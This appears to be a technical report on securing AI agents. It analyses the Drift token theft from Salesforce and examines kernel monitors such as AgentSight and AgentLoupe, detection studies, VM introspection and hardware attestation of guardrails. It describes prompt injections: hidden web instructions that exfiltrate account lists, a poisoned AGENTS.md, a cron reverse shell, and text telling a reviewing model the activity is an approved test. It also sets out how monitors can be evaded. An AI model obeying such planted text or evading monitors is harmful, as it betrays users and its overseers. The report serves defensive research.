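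Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The identity-software company Okta later made the stronger claim that attackers had compromised the business applications of more than 700 entities. A stolen token did not always lead to data loss. Okta's Salesforce system rejected the stolen token, and Elastic found that the breach had exposed one email account but had not affected its Salesforce data. The number of organisations that lost records is unknown.

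None of the companies involved has published how the attack was first detected. Salesloft said only, in its initial notice, that it had "detected a security issue in the Drift application". Several customers learned of the theft from someone else. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare six days after the main theft of its data, and the security company Tanium also learned from a notification, according to Cyber Daily. Okta found the failed attempts against it only after it heard about the breach and searched its logs.

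### Five days in Cloudflare's Salesforce account

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, published a timeline of the theft with times given to the second. The attackers logged in with the stolen credential at 22:14 on 12 August and listed every type of record in the account. The next day they retrieved the structure of the support cases and ran a broad query on them. On 14 August they counted accounts, contacts and users, checked that the system was live and not a test copy, and looked up the limit on how much data they could request.

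The attackers then stopped for almost two days. On 16 August they counted the support cases. At 11:11 on 17 August they logged in from a new address, counted the cases again and started a bulk export, which took 3 minutes 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished.

The deletion removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues found that deleting jobs had not affected Salesforce's logs. The attackers evidently had permission to delete the jobs but not the records of them. An agent's own log is often not separated in this way, as the attacks on OpenClaw showed.

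The stolen cases contained customers' contact details and correspondence but no attachments. Some customers had pasted passwords or keys into their messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted such credentials, including AWS keys, so a single stolen permission could lead to others. On 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but suggests it could have been in another Drift customer's data.

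| Record | What it would show of the theft |
|---|---|
| Drift's conversations with website visitors | Nothing, because the attackers queried Salesforce directly |
| Cloudflare's own machines and network | Nothing of the export, which went from Salesforce to the attackers |
| Salesforce's logs | Logins, addresses, queries, the export and the deletion, all under Drift's identity |
| Logs of Drift's AWS environment | Possibly the theft of the tokens, but not their later use from elsewhere |

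The first two rows are inferred from the attackers' route, since nobody has published Drift's conversation logs, but the inference is strong. A session monitor could have classified every Drift conversation correctly and still had nothing to flag.

### Detecting a stolen token at the remote service

Salesforce's logs offered three kinds of evidence, which differ in how easily an attacker could have disguised them.

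The network address was the most useful sign of compromise. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published list of addresses, and that customers should suspect any successful connection that uses a Drift token from another address. Google's report lists 20 addresses that the attackers used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and the other two were rented from AWS and DigitalOcean. In Cloudflare's timeline, the attackers used only the two rented addresses. An alert for Tor traffic would have missed the theft from Cloudflare, but checking addresses against Drift's list would have caught it at the first login.

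The client identifier, the name and version a program usually sends with a request, is weaker evidence because the sender chooses it. One of the attackers' programs used "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which stands out, but another used the default name of a common Python library. The attackers could also have copied the name Drift normally sent.

The queries were harder to disguise. A website chat agent has little reason to list every type of record, check the limits on data requests and then export all support cases. An alert based only on the volume of data would have been little help, because the export took just over three minutes and an analyst would probably have read the alert after the export had finished. The earlier queries would have given Cloudflare more than four days to notice the attackers if anyone had been monitoring what Drift's account normally did.

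Customers can't always see this evidence. Some of it is in Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs, which customers have to turn on, and Larsen and colleagues advise asking Salesforce's support team for the exact queries. Cloudflare considers logs of traffic between two outside services essential but warns that they can be difficult to collect.

Okta had configured its Salesforce instance to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), this was the most important control in stopping the attack. CyberScoop reports that Okta found a "short burst of attempts" from outside the permitted range. A valid token used from an unapproved address is strong evidence of theft, so an immediate alert might have exposed the campaign earlier, but Okta does not describe one.

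Few companies set such limits. CyberScoop describes setting them as manual, laborious and dependent on every supplier, and Okta adds that many online services don't offer the feature. Salesforce did offer it, and Drift had published its IP addresses before the attack. Gainsight, another supplier whose Salesforce tokens were stolen, starting in late October 2025, had also published its addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the attackers used the same method and credits the same kind of control with protecting Okta again.

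Limiting access to approved IP addresses might not have stopped the attackers, because they had access to Drift's AWS environment. If they could have sent their queries from the servers Drift normally used, the requests would have come from approved addresses.

### When the agent misuses its own permission

An attacker can also get the agent to use the token without stealing it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes it as a correctly authenticated agent that uses its privileges against the wrong target because of attacker-controlled input.

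If a website visitor's message led Drift's chat agent to look up another customer's support case and repeat the contents, the agent would use its real token from its usual server, and Salesforce would log the query under the same identity as in the theft. Nobody reports that this happened to Drift.

| Evidence | Stolen token | Confused deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's session record | Nothing | The visitor's message, the query and the reply |
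| Identity in Salesforce's log | Drift | Drift |
| Network address | The attacker's, unless the attacker works from Drift's servers | Drift's |
| Query | Often broad, such as a count or bulk export | Possibly an ordinary lookup of one case |

The best place to detect one attack is therefore a poor place to detect the other. A monitor at Salesforce could detect the thief's IP address or bulk export but would probably not flag a single lookup by the real agent. A session monitor could detect that the visitor had no right to the case.

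While the Drift theft was under way, Salesforce was strengthening its defences against prompt injection. On 14 August 2025 it announced that its agent product, Agentforce, would ask for human confirmation before updating a customer's contact details. On 25 August it extended this to actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. These checks apply to an agent's actions, so they did not cover the attackers, who were using Drift's tokens without an agent.

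An investigator could tell the two attacks apart by checking whether each query in Salesforce's log has a matching tool call in the agent's session record. If there is no match, someone else may have used the token, or the agent's software may have made a query that it did not log. If there is a match, the session may show why the agent made the query. The comparison is easiest if both records share an identifier, which agent systems often lack. Otsuka and colleagues note that an MCP tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that authorised it, and that calls are scattered across the logs of separate tools.

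### What the proposed remedies prevent and reveal

Narrow scopes reduce what an attacker can reach, whether the attacker steals the token or tricks the agent. They can also make an intrusion visible. If Drift's token had covered only the records it needed, the attackers would have been refused repeatedly as they surveyed Cloudflare's account. Narrow scopes don't help when the agent needs the same data the attacker wants.

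Short lifetimes limit how long a copied token works. A ten-minute access token would still have lasted long enough for the final export, though not for the days of preparation. Refresh tokens weaken this protection because a thief who can use one can keep getting new access tokens. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. The attackers were in its Salesforce account for under five days, so a weekly change might or might not have interrupted them. If they still had access to Drift's servers, they could have copied the replacement.

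*Who Governs the Machine* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a stricter approach, just-in-time provisioning, in which a system grants access for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. An attacker would then find no useful permissions to steal from an idle agent. This approach would suit an agent that does occasional jobs better than a chat agent that serves visitors all day.

**Tokens bound to a key.** A key-bound token works only for someone who can also use a particular private key. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, also known as RFC 9449, does this with signatures. The application creates a private key and a matching public key, *K*. When the service issues a token, it ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key, *f*. The application then sends *K* with each request, along with a new signature that covers details such as the request's address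 and time. The service accepts the request only if the signature is valid under *K* and

hash(*K*) = *f*

A thief with only the token cannot produce the signature, and the service can reject a reused signature. RFC 8705 achieves a similar result with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. The service ties the token to the application's certificate and accepts the token only over a connection in which the sender proves it holds the certificate's private key.

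Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, says this control prevents the replay of stolen tokens that was central to the Drift attack. That depends on where Drift would have kept the private key. The attackers took tokens from Drift's cloud environment and secrets from environment variables, so they might also have taken a private key stored in either place. A hardware module can sign requests without releasing its key. Attackers in control of the host could still use the module to sign requests, but only through that host, and they would lose access when Salesloft removed them.

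RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, lets an agent trade a user's token for a new one. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the new token has a `sub` field for the user and an `act` field for the agent, so a service's log can distinguish "Alice" from "the sales agent acting for Alice". This would help an investigator choose which session to read, but it doesn't stop theft. If an attacker copies the new token and it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, the log will still show Alice and the sales agent. In the confused-deputy case, where a malicious message tricks the agent into misusing its access, both names would be correct, but neither would identify the person who wrote the message.

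Workload identity lets a running program obtain short-lived credentials by showing what it is, so it doesn't need to store a long-lived secret. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for these identities, and SPIRE is the software that issues them. Before issuing a credential, SPIRE checks properties of the program such as its user account, its container image and the cloud machine it runs on. A thief's computer elsewhere would fail these checks, but malicious code inside the approved program would pass them because SPIRE doesn't assess what the program will do next. Hardware attestation can strengthen the check on the machine.

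The table shows how well each remedy works if attackers control the host where the agent keeps its keys, which is close to what happened at Drift.

| Remedy | Against a token copied to another machine | If attackers control the agent's host |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Limit the damage | Limit the damage in the same way |
| Short lifetimes | End access soon, unless the thief can refresh the token | Fail, because the host keeps receiving new tokens |
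| Address limits | Block it and record the refusal | Fail if the host's address is on the approved list |
| Key-bound tokens | Block it if the key stayed behind | Fail while the attackers control the host, and afterwards if they copied the key |
| Token exchange | Names the user and agent but does not block it | Names the same user and agent |
| Workload identity | Stops the thief obtaining new credentials | Fails if the attackers' code can pass as the approved program |

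Of these, only narrow scopes offer the same protection in both columns. Token exchange doesn't block the attackers in either case. The other four remedies make a copied token less useful outside the compromised host, which pushes attackers to work through that host, where its owner has a chance to notice them.

A token vault keeps the real credentials off the agent's host and gives the agent references to present when it makes calls. Otsuka and colleagues say that stealing from the agent then yields nothing usable. Attackers could still make calls through the vault for as long as they control the agent. A supplier's vault would also be an attractive target because, like Drift's environment, it would hold many customers' permissions in one place.

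### What agent platforms had adopted

Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026 and found that only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, the key does not show the remote service which agent made a request, so an investigator may be unable to find the right session even with a complete log.

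MCP had adopted OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over the web. OAuth 2.1 requires PKCE, a check that stops someone who intercepts the one-time code in step 4 from exchanging it for a token. PKCE does not protect a token stolen later, so it would not have stopped the Drift thefts. MCP also lacked separate authentication for each tool, so an agent that had logged in to a server could use every tool the server offered. This made narrow scopes difficult to enforce.

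Some production systems were using workload identity. The payments company Block was running agents with SPIFFE, OAuth and WIMSE, a related set of drafts for identifying programs across clouds. Version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, which stores secrets for other software, accepted SPIFFE credentials, so an agent could retrieve a secret without needing a separate password for Vault.

Standards for agents were less mature than these products suggest. One draft submitted to the IETF combines workload identity with signed requests and a record of the agent's owner, but its security section still read "TODO Security". Otsuka and colleagues also found no production-ready way to trace permission through a chain of agents. If a person's agent passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the service that the third agent calls has no standard way to verify that each agent stayed within what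 the person allowed.

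## Watching the agent from the operating system with AgentSight and AgentLoupe

The thieves who used Drift's tokens worked from their own computers, so the agent's host had no record of their queries. Malicious hooks, skill scripts and libraries do run on the host, and they need the kernel to start a program, open a file or make a connection, so a monitor in the kernel can record these events even if the harness logs nothing. It is harder to tell which of these events the user's task required. AgentSight and AgentLoupe, two research systems built on eBPF, try to link each event to the model exchange that led to it.

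### How AgentSight connects replies to actions

An eBPF probe is a small program attached to a function. The kernel runs the probe whenever the function is called, and the probe can copy the data passing through. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of probes.

One set of probes reads the model traffic. A harness encrypts its messages to the model provider, usually by passing plain text to a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches the probes to the library functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, where they copy each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. This requires no support from the harness and no proxy.

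The other set records new processes, opened files and network connections in the kernel. A filter keeps events from the agent's process and everything it starts, and discards the rest.

AgentSight then uses three signals to connect a reply to the actions that follow it:

- **Ancestry:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
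- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

Suppose the model's reply includes a request to run `login_test.py`, and 200 milliseconds later the harness starts Python with that file name. The parent process, the timing and the file name all connect the reply to the new process. A second language model then reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

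This arrangement avoids one weakness of tracing libraries that run inside the agent. AgentSight's probe copies each reply as it leaves the encryption library, and the kernel records the command that actually runs. If malicious code in the agent swaps the command in between, the two don't match. But a reply altered by a model router would still look genuine.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a single prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified the activity as an attack with high confidence.

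The test included only one attack and no harmless runs, so it does not measure how often the second model raises false alarms. The agent carried out the theft through its own commands, which a session record would normally contain. The test therefore shows that AgentSight can reassemble an attack, but not that it catches attacks a session monitor would miss.

In tests with three runs of each task, AgentSight slowed Claude Code's work by 3.4% for studying a code project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project. Zheng and colleagues report an overhead of under 3%, which is the average across the tasks; the first two exceeded it.

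### Labels that outlast the agent

All three signals can fail if the harm comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an attack that uses cron, the standard Linux job scheduler. The attacker has an agent install an hourly job that opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the machine. The agent may have exited long before the job runs. Cron starts the job, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent, and AgentSight's filter discards it. An hour is also far outside a half-second window.

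AgentLoupe reads model traffic the same way AgentSight does, but it also numbers each new prompt and has the kernel attach that number to whatever the agent touches. In the cron example, the number travels as follows.

1. The harness sends the prompt, and AgentLoupe labels the sending thread with a new number.
2. The agent starts a shell, which inherits the number. The shell writes a script and an entry in cron's schedule, and AgentLoupe labels both files.
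3. The agent exits, but the files keep their labels.
4. An hour later, cron opens the schedule and takes on the number. It starts a new shell, which inherits the number and runs the script.
5. The shell connects to the attacker, and AgentLoupe labels the connection.

An investigator who finds the suspicious connection can look up its number and read the prompt that started the attack. In the researchers' test, AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and preserved the whole attack path. A language model analysed the entries, rated the attack threat level 5, and reported the scheduled job and the reverse shell.

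A session monitor could have flagged this attack earlier, when the agent wrote the job. The label is mainly useful in the investigation, because it explains a connection that would otherwise seem to come from cron. Bao and colleagues infer AgentSight's failure from its design and list side-by-side tests of such cases as future work.

The other example is a poisoned instruction file. In one session, an agent wrote a line into AGENTS.md that told later agents to run a certain command when they received an ordinary query. In a separate session, an agent read the file and ran the command, which printed "hacked". AgentLoupe gave the second session's prompt its own number and linked it to the number on the file, so an investigator could trace the command back to the session that wrote the instruction.

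The same method should help with a file like the AGENTS.md that a library planted in NVIDIA's test on Codex. The agent had started the program that loaded the library, so the new file would be labeled with the number of the user's request.

Labels add more overhead than AgentSight's approach, especially when a task starts many processes and writes many files. Bao and colleagues measured both systems with Claude Code, averaging five runs of each task.

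| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code project | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure can only be chance variation, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

Labels can also spread too far. For example, a backup program that reads one labelled file takes on the label and could pass it to every file it then writes, until the label is almost useless for identifying what the agent caused. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number for each independent prompt, never replacing newer labels with older ones, and letting users set expiry times and exclude noisy programs. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains and that they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread.

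*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also labels processes and files, but doesn't read the model traffic. In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. The system rebuilt the full chain in all 120 runs, which were split evenly across two kinds of processor and two ways of storing labels. The overhead was 0.2% to 3.5%. All the runs repeated this one scenario, so they show that the mechanism is reliable but not that it would handle other attacks.

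Agent-Warden keeps its file labels in memory and loses them when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. AgentLoupe's labels are stored in eBPF's in-memory tables, so a restart would probably erase them too. An attacker could exploit this by scheduling a job to run after the next restart.

### What kernel records add to detection

Neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe has a reported detection rate. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much kernel records help detect attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each session ran in its own container, where the Linux tool strace logged about 3,500 system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The attacks included altered versions of 31 real MCP servers and malicious files, web pages and user requests.

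The researchers gave ten detectors evidence from the session (the tool list, prompts and transcript), evidence from the kernel, or both. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen malicious session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the ten detectors' average AUROC for five of the twelve attack types.

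| Attack | Session evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning an audit log (11 cases) | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Instructions in a retrieved document | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Session evidence was little better than guessing when a tool read a credential and wrote it to a log, because neither step appeared in the transcript. Kernel evidence trailed session evidence most when the attack used instructions in retrieved documents, which changed the text the agent worked with but hardly changed the system calls. Adding kernel evidence to session evidence improved the average score for all twelve attack types.

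For the altered MCP servers, the researchers also reported how many attacks specific detectors caught and how often they raised false alarms. Falco, a widely used open-source monitor that applies fixed rules to system calls, ran on the full set of sessions.

| Detector | Evidence | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Falco's default rules | Kernel | 100% | 100% |
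| Qwen3-80B, given examples | Both | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| XGBoost, a statistical classifier | Both | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | Kernel | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Falco flagged everything because its rules are meant for servers, where opening a shell or creating a hidden file is unusual. Claude Code does such things in ordinary sessions. Cisco's scanner failed because it checks the tool list for known phrases, and 52 of the 82 malicious alterations left that list unchanged, as the backdoor in postmark-mcp did.

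The strong results call for some caution. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the attack left a recognisable sign in the session or kernel evidence, so attacks that left none could not count as misses. The trained detectors had also learned from the same types of attack that appeared in the test.

When the researchers withheld a whole family of attacks from training, Llama still scored 0.922 from kernel evidence alone. Hiding network addresses and temporary file names lowered the score to 0.759. The test attacks sent their data to addresses reserved for documentation, so the model may have learned to recognise those addresses. Hiding these details may also have removed useful evidence, since the destination of stolen data matters in real attacks too. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

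Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one harness. The TabPFN classifier scored 0.874 on unfamiliar attacks in Claude Code but 0.662 on a different agent, even though the attack types there were familiar. The researchers traced the drop to a count of temporary files. Claude Code creates some in every session, while the other agent created none in more than half of its sessions.

### A malicious plugin hook among ordinary hooks

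None of these tests included a plugin hook, so what follows is inferred from the monitors' designs. One hook in the HookPry study copied passwords from environment variables before a tool call. The kernel would record the hook's process, but the captured replies would contain only the tool call, so the main clue would be a command with no matching request in the replies.

AgentSight might hide that clue. The hook's process descends from the agent and starts soon after a reply, so two of the three signals would connect it to the model, and only the arguments would differ. AgentLoupe would label the hook with the number of the user's current request, as it would a command the model had asked for. The label shows which request the harness was handling when the process started, not who chose the command. Either system would need an extra rule to find hooks, one that compares each new command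 with the tool calls in the captured reply. The rule would miss hooks that run inside Claude Code's own process.

Legitimate hooks would trigger the same rule. A hook that formats code after every edit also runs without a request from the model, and so do the small helper programs that a harness starts for itself. How useful an alarm is depends on how rare malicious hooks are. Let *p* be the share of sessions with a malicious hook, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Then the share of alarms that are real is

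*p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, all with legitimate hooks, and a malicious hook also runs in 10 of them, so *p* is 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the rates in the last two rows below come from King and colleagues' test of altered MCP servers and might be quite different for hooks.

| Detector | Malicious sessions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
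|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every unrequested command | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Llama's rates (98.1% caught, 2.6% flagged) | About 10 | About 260 | 3.6% |
| XGBoost at a stricter setting (86.2% caught, 0.9% flagged) | About 9 | About 88 | 9% |

Even with the stricter setting, an analyst would open ten false alarms for every real one. Reviewing hook commands instead of sessions would greatly reduce this workload. If the company had already approved the 50 hook commands that its plugins normally use, a malicious update that added one new command would produce one alert, however many sessions ran it. If legitimate updates added five new commands in the same week, one alert in six would be real. To avoid the gap in Codex's hook review, the monitor would also need to hash the scripts that hooks run.

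### Where the probes fail

Reading model traffic depends on finding the right function in the right library. *Connection Escrow* (2026) uses a similar probe to decide whether an agent may make a connection. It covers OpenSSL and Go's encryption library, but the Rust library Rustls needs a separate probe. If a developer has removed the function names from a program, someone has to supply the function's location by hand.

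Malicious code can avoid the probe by including its own encryption library. *Connection Escrow* therefore uses content checks to protect an honest agent that reads hostile text, and control over connections to defend against hostile code. The kernel can record or hold a connection even when nobody can read its contents. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) reports that these probes also miss code that a program copies straight into memory, because Linux attaches them only when a program loads code in the usual way.

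*AgentBouncer* (2026) reads web traffic through a decrypting proxy, so it does not need a probe in each library. The proxy captures the address and full contents of each web request, but only the destination of other kinds of connection. *AgentBouncer* also has the kernel hold certain system calls until a separate program has examined them, so it can block actions as well as record them.

Either a probe or a proxy could in principle have exposed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp, but AgentLoupe would need changes. It keeps only traffic it recognises as prompts, replies or tool calls, so it would discard an ordinary request to a mail provider.

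Malicious code inside the harness's own process is harder to distinguish from the agent. Kernel records show which process opened a file, but not which library inside that process did so. If a compromised SDK reads a credentials file, the record looks the same as when the harness reads it. Such code could also falsify the model traffic. AgentLoupe recognises a prompt partly by keywords, so it might assign a new number to text made to look like a new prompt, which would separate the code's later actions from the request they belong to.

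An attacker with administrator rights can remove the probes or stop the program that collects their output. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads their monitor have not been compromised. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly excludes attackers who control the kernel or hold the Linux privilege for loading eBPF programs. Immediately sending each record to another machine would at least preserve the evidence from before the takeover, and a sudden end to the records would be a reason to investigate.

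The four labelling and tracing systems described here run on Linux, so they would not have helped the Mac and Windows users whom ClawHavoc targeted. King and colleagues could tell which session an event belonged to because each session had its own container. They leave agents built into code editors and desktop applications to future work, which excludes many of the agents developers use.

### Separating analysis from authority

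AgentSight and AgentLoupe give their traces to a language model, and the traces contain text that an attacker may have written. A malicious web page could instruct the agent and also tell any reviewing model that the activity is an approved test. NVIDIA's planted comment to AI summarisers was a simple version of this.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that an agent can attack its monitor this way without breaking any rules. The task may authorise the agent to write a report, and the report may contain instructions for whatever model reads it next. A one-way connection, which lets records reach the monitor but stops the agent from sending it commands, does not help because the hostile text is in the records.

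In Brömme's design, the language model analyses evidence but does not make decisions. Ordinary software first collects the records and puts them in a standard form. The model then reads them in isolation and returns a claim, such as "this command does not fit the task". It holds no credentials and cannot block anything or change the rules, the monitor's settings, stored evidence or earlier findings. Separate software compares the claim and the other evidence with a fixed set of expectations, and people control changes to that set.

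A model misled by hostile text can then do less damage, but it can still be wrong. If the rules let a "no threat found" result close a case, an attacker who tricks the model into giving that result needs no further authority. Brömme therefore says the monitor should record where each claim came from, and should not count a model's reading of an agent's output as independent confirmation of what the agent did.

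The design also distinguishes an event that the monitor did not record from one that it could not have recorded. Each expectation has one of four states: observed, unobserved, violated or unknown. Suppose a person must approve every payment. If the approval log was working but contains no approval, the state is "unobserved", and if the log was down, it is "unknown". Even "unobserved" does not prove that nobody approved the payment, since someone could have approved it outside the system.

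This distinction would matter for hooks. If a harness used Rustls and the monitor had no probe for it, every command would appear to lack a request from the model. A simple rule would raise an alarm for each command, whereas Brömme's design would report "unknown". The paper is a draft with no experiments, so nobody knows how often a working system would give that result.

ActPlane implements one part of this separation. It turns rules such as "don't commit code until the tests have passed" into fixed checks in the kernel. A privileged program loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can later add rules that restrict itself further, but it cannot weaken the ones already loaded. On a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, these checks prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. A language model wrote the rules, but it did so before the agent began the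 tasks and could encounter any hostile text in them.

### Moving the monitor outside the machine

A monitor in the kernel can't be relied on once an attacker controls the kernel. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed moving the monitor one layer below the kernel to address a familiar trade-off. Monitoring software on a machine can inspect almost everything there, but an intruder on that machine can disable it. A monitor on the network is much harder to reach but has little information about what happens inside the machine.

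This solution uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Software called a hypervisor gives each virtual machine its memory, disk and processor time. The monitor works with the hypervisor from outside the virtual machine, so it can read all of the machine's memory and pause the machine when certain events occur. An intruder who takes over the operating system inside would still have to break through the hypervisor to reach the monitor.

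The monitor receives raw memory, so it needs a description of how the operating system arranges its data to find things like the table of running processes. The semantic gap is therefore wider than for eBPF, which starts with events such as "this process opened this file".

Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire. One of its checks, the "lie detector", queried the operating system for information such as its list of running processes and compared the results with what Livewire found in memory. A process that appeared in memory but not in the list suggested that an intruder was hiding it. Comparing an agent's session record with kernel events uses the same principle, but Livewire checked the kernel itself.

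If the agent runs in a virtual machine, such a monitor could check whether the eBPF probes are still in place and whether the kernel is hiding a process. Recovering a prompt or explaining why a hook ran would take much more work. An intruder who controls the kernel can rearrange its data so that the monitor misreads it, and a flaw in the hypervisor could expose the monitor to attack.

The method also requires trusting whoever runs the hypervisor, often a cloud provider, who can read everything in the agent's memory. A trusted execution environment is meant to block this access, but it would also block the monitor's. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* reports the same conflict for eBPF programs, which cannot read hardware-protected memory. A customer who wants both privacy and monitoring would have to put the monitor inside the protected area and get proof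 from the hardware that the monitor is intact.

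## Hardware attestation of agents and their guardrails

A compromised kernel can feed false data to every monitor on the same machine. A file-integrity monitor reads files through the kernel, an eBPF probe runs inside it, and the harness writes its session record through it. Remote attestation provides evidence to someone on another machine. A chip records the software that the machine loaded and signs the record. The kernel can pass the signed record along, but any change to it makes the signature invalid.

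### How a chip records what a machine loads

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. When the machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash to the TPM, which updates a register:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*). Malware that loads late can add to the register, but it cannot remove its own hash, because an earlier component recorded it before the malware ran. To restore the value of a clean machine, the malware would need an input that hashes to that value, and nobody knows how to find one for a sound hash function.

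Suppose a machine loads a kernel, a harness and one plugin, and an update then changes a single line of the plugin.

| After loading | Register with the old plugin | Register with the new plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | *a* | *a* |
| Harness | *b* | *b* |
| Plugin, if the harness measures it | *c* | *d* |
| Plugin, if the harness does not measure it | *b* | *b* |

If the harness measures the plugin, even a small edit produces unrelated final values, *c* and *d*. If it does not, both machines end with *b*, and no report based on this register could reveal the change. Measurement at start-up normally covers the firmware and the operating system, so someone has to extend it to plugins.

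Any update, harmless or malicious, changes the register's value. Ten plugins with three approved versions each would give 59,049 acceptable final values. Verifiers can avoid listing them all by also requesting a log of the individual hashes. They run the log through the formula and check that the result matches the signed value. The log can stay in an ordinary file because altering it would change the result.

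### Checking the report from elsewhere

RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, divides the work among three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values (measurements of approved software) and with the chip maker's statements about its chips and keys. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. For example, a mail provider could be the relying party when it decides whether to accept an agent's requests.

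*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on an attestation report. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match the reference value, and the report must be fresh. To test freshness, the verifier sends a nonce, a number used only once, and checks that the signed report contains it. Without this check, an attacker could resend a report saved before the compromise. RFC 9334 also allows synchronised clocks or shared period markers to establish freshness.

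The reference values determine what counts as approved software. Bicakci's design is for a public agency that uses a model to help assess grant applications, and he sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of these values. He proposes that the agency sign the list when it adopts a policy and record it in a transparency log, so that it cannot later redefine the correct configuration. He would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

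A TPM's report normally covers the whole machine, including a large kernel that may contain flaws. A trusted execution environment reduces the amount of code that users must trust. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects part of a program. Their reports cover only the code in the protected area. A malicious host kernel does not make the report false, but it can still stop the program or cut its network connection.

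### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and can block them. A developer who offers an agent as an online service may claim to use one, but users cannot inspect the service to check, and the developer may have good reasons to keep the agent's prompts private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove, without revealing the agent, that the guardrail ran.

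1. The developer combines a public guardrail with a public wrapper program, which passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and replies through the guardrail.
2. A Nitro Enclave, the trusted execution environment on AWS, loads and measures this package, including the small Linux system it needs.
3. The package loads the developer's private agent, which the enclave does not measure.
4. The agent can reach its model only through a proxy in the enclave, where the guardrail examines the traffic.
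5. The enclave signs a report containing the package's measurement *m* and a hash of the user's input *x* and the reply *r*, *d* = H(*x*, *r*).
6. The user calculates the expected *m* from the public code, then checks *m*, *d* and the signature.

If the checks pass, the user knows that this exact guardrail code ran when the agent produced this reply to this input. The user doesn't need access to the agent, and checking takes about 5 milliseconds.

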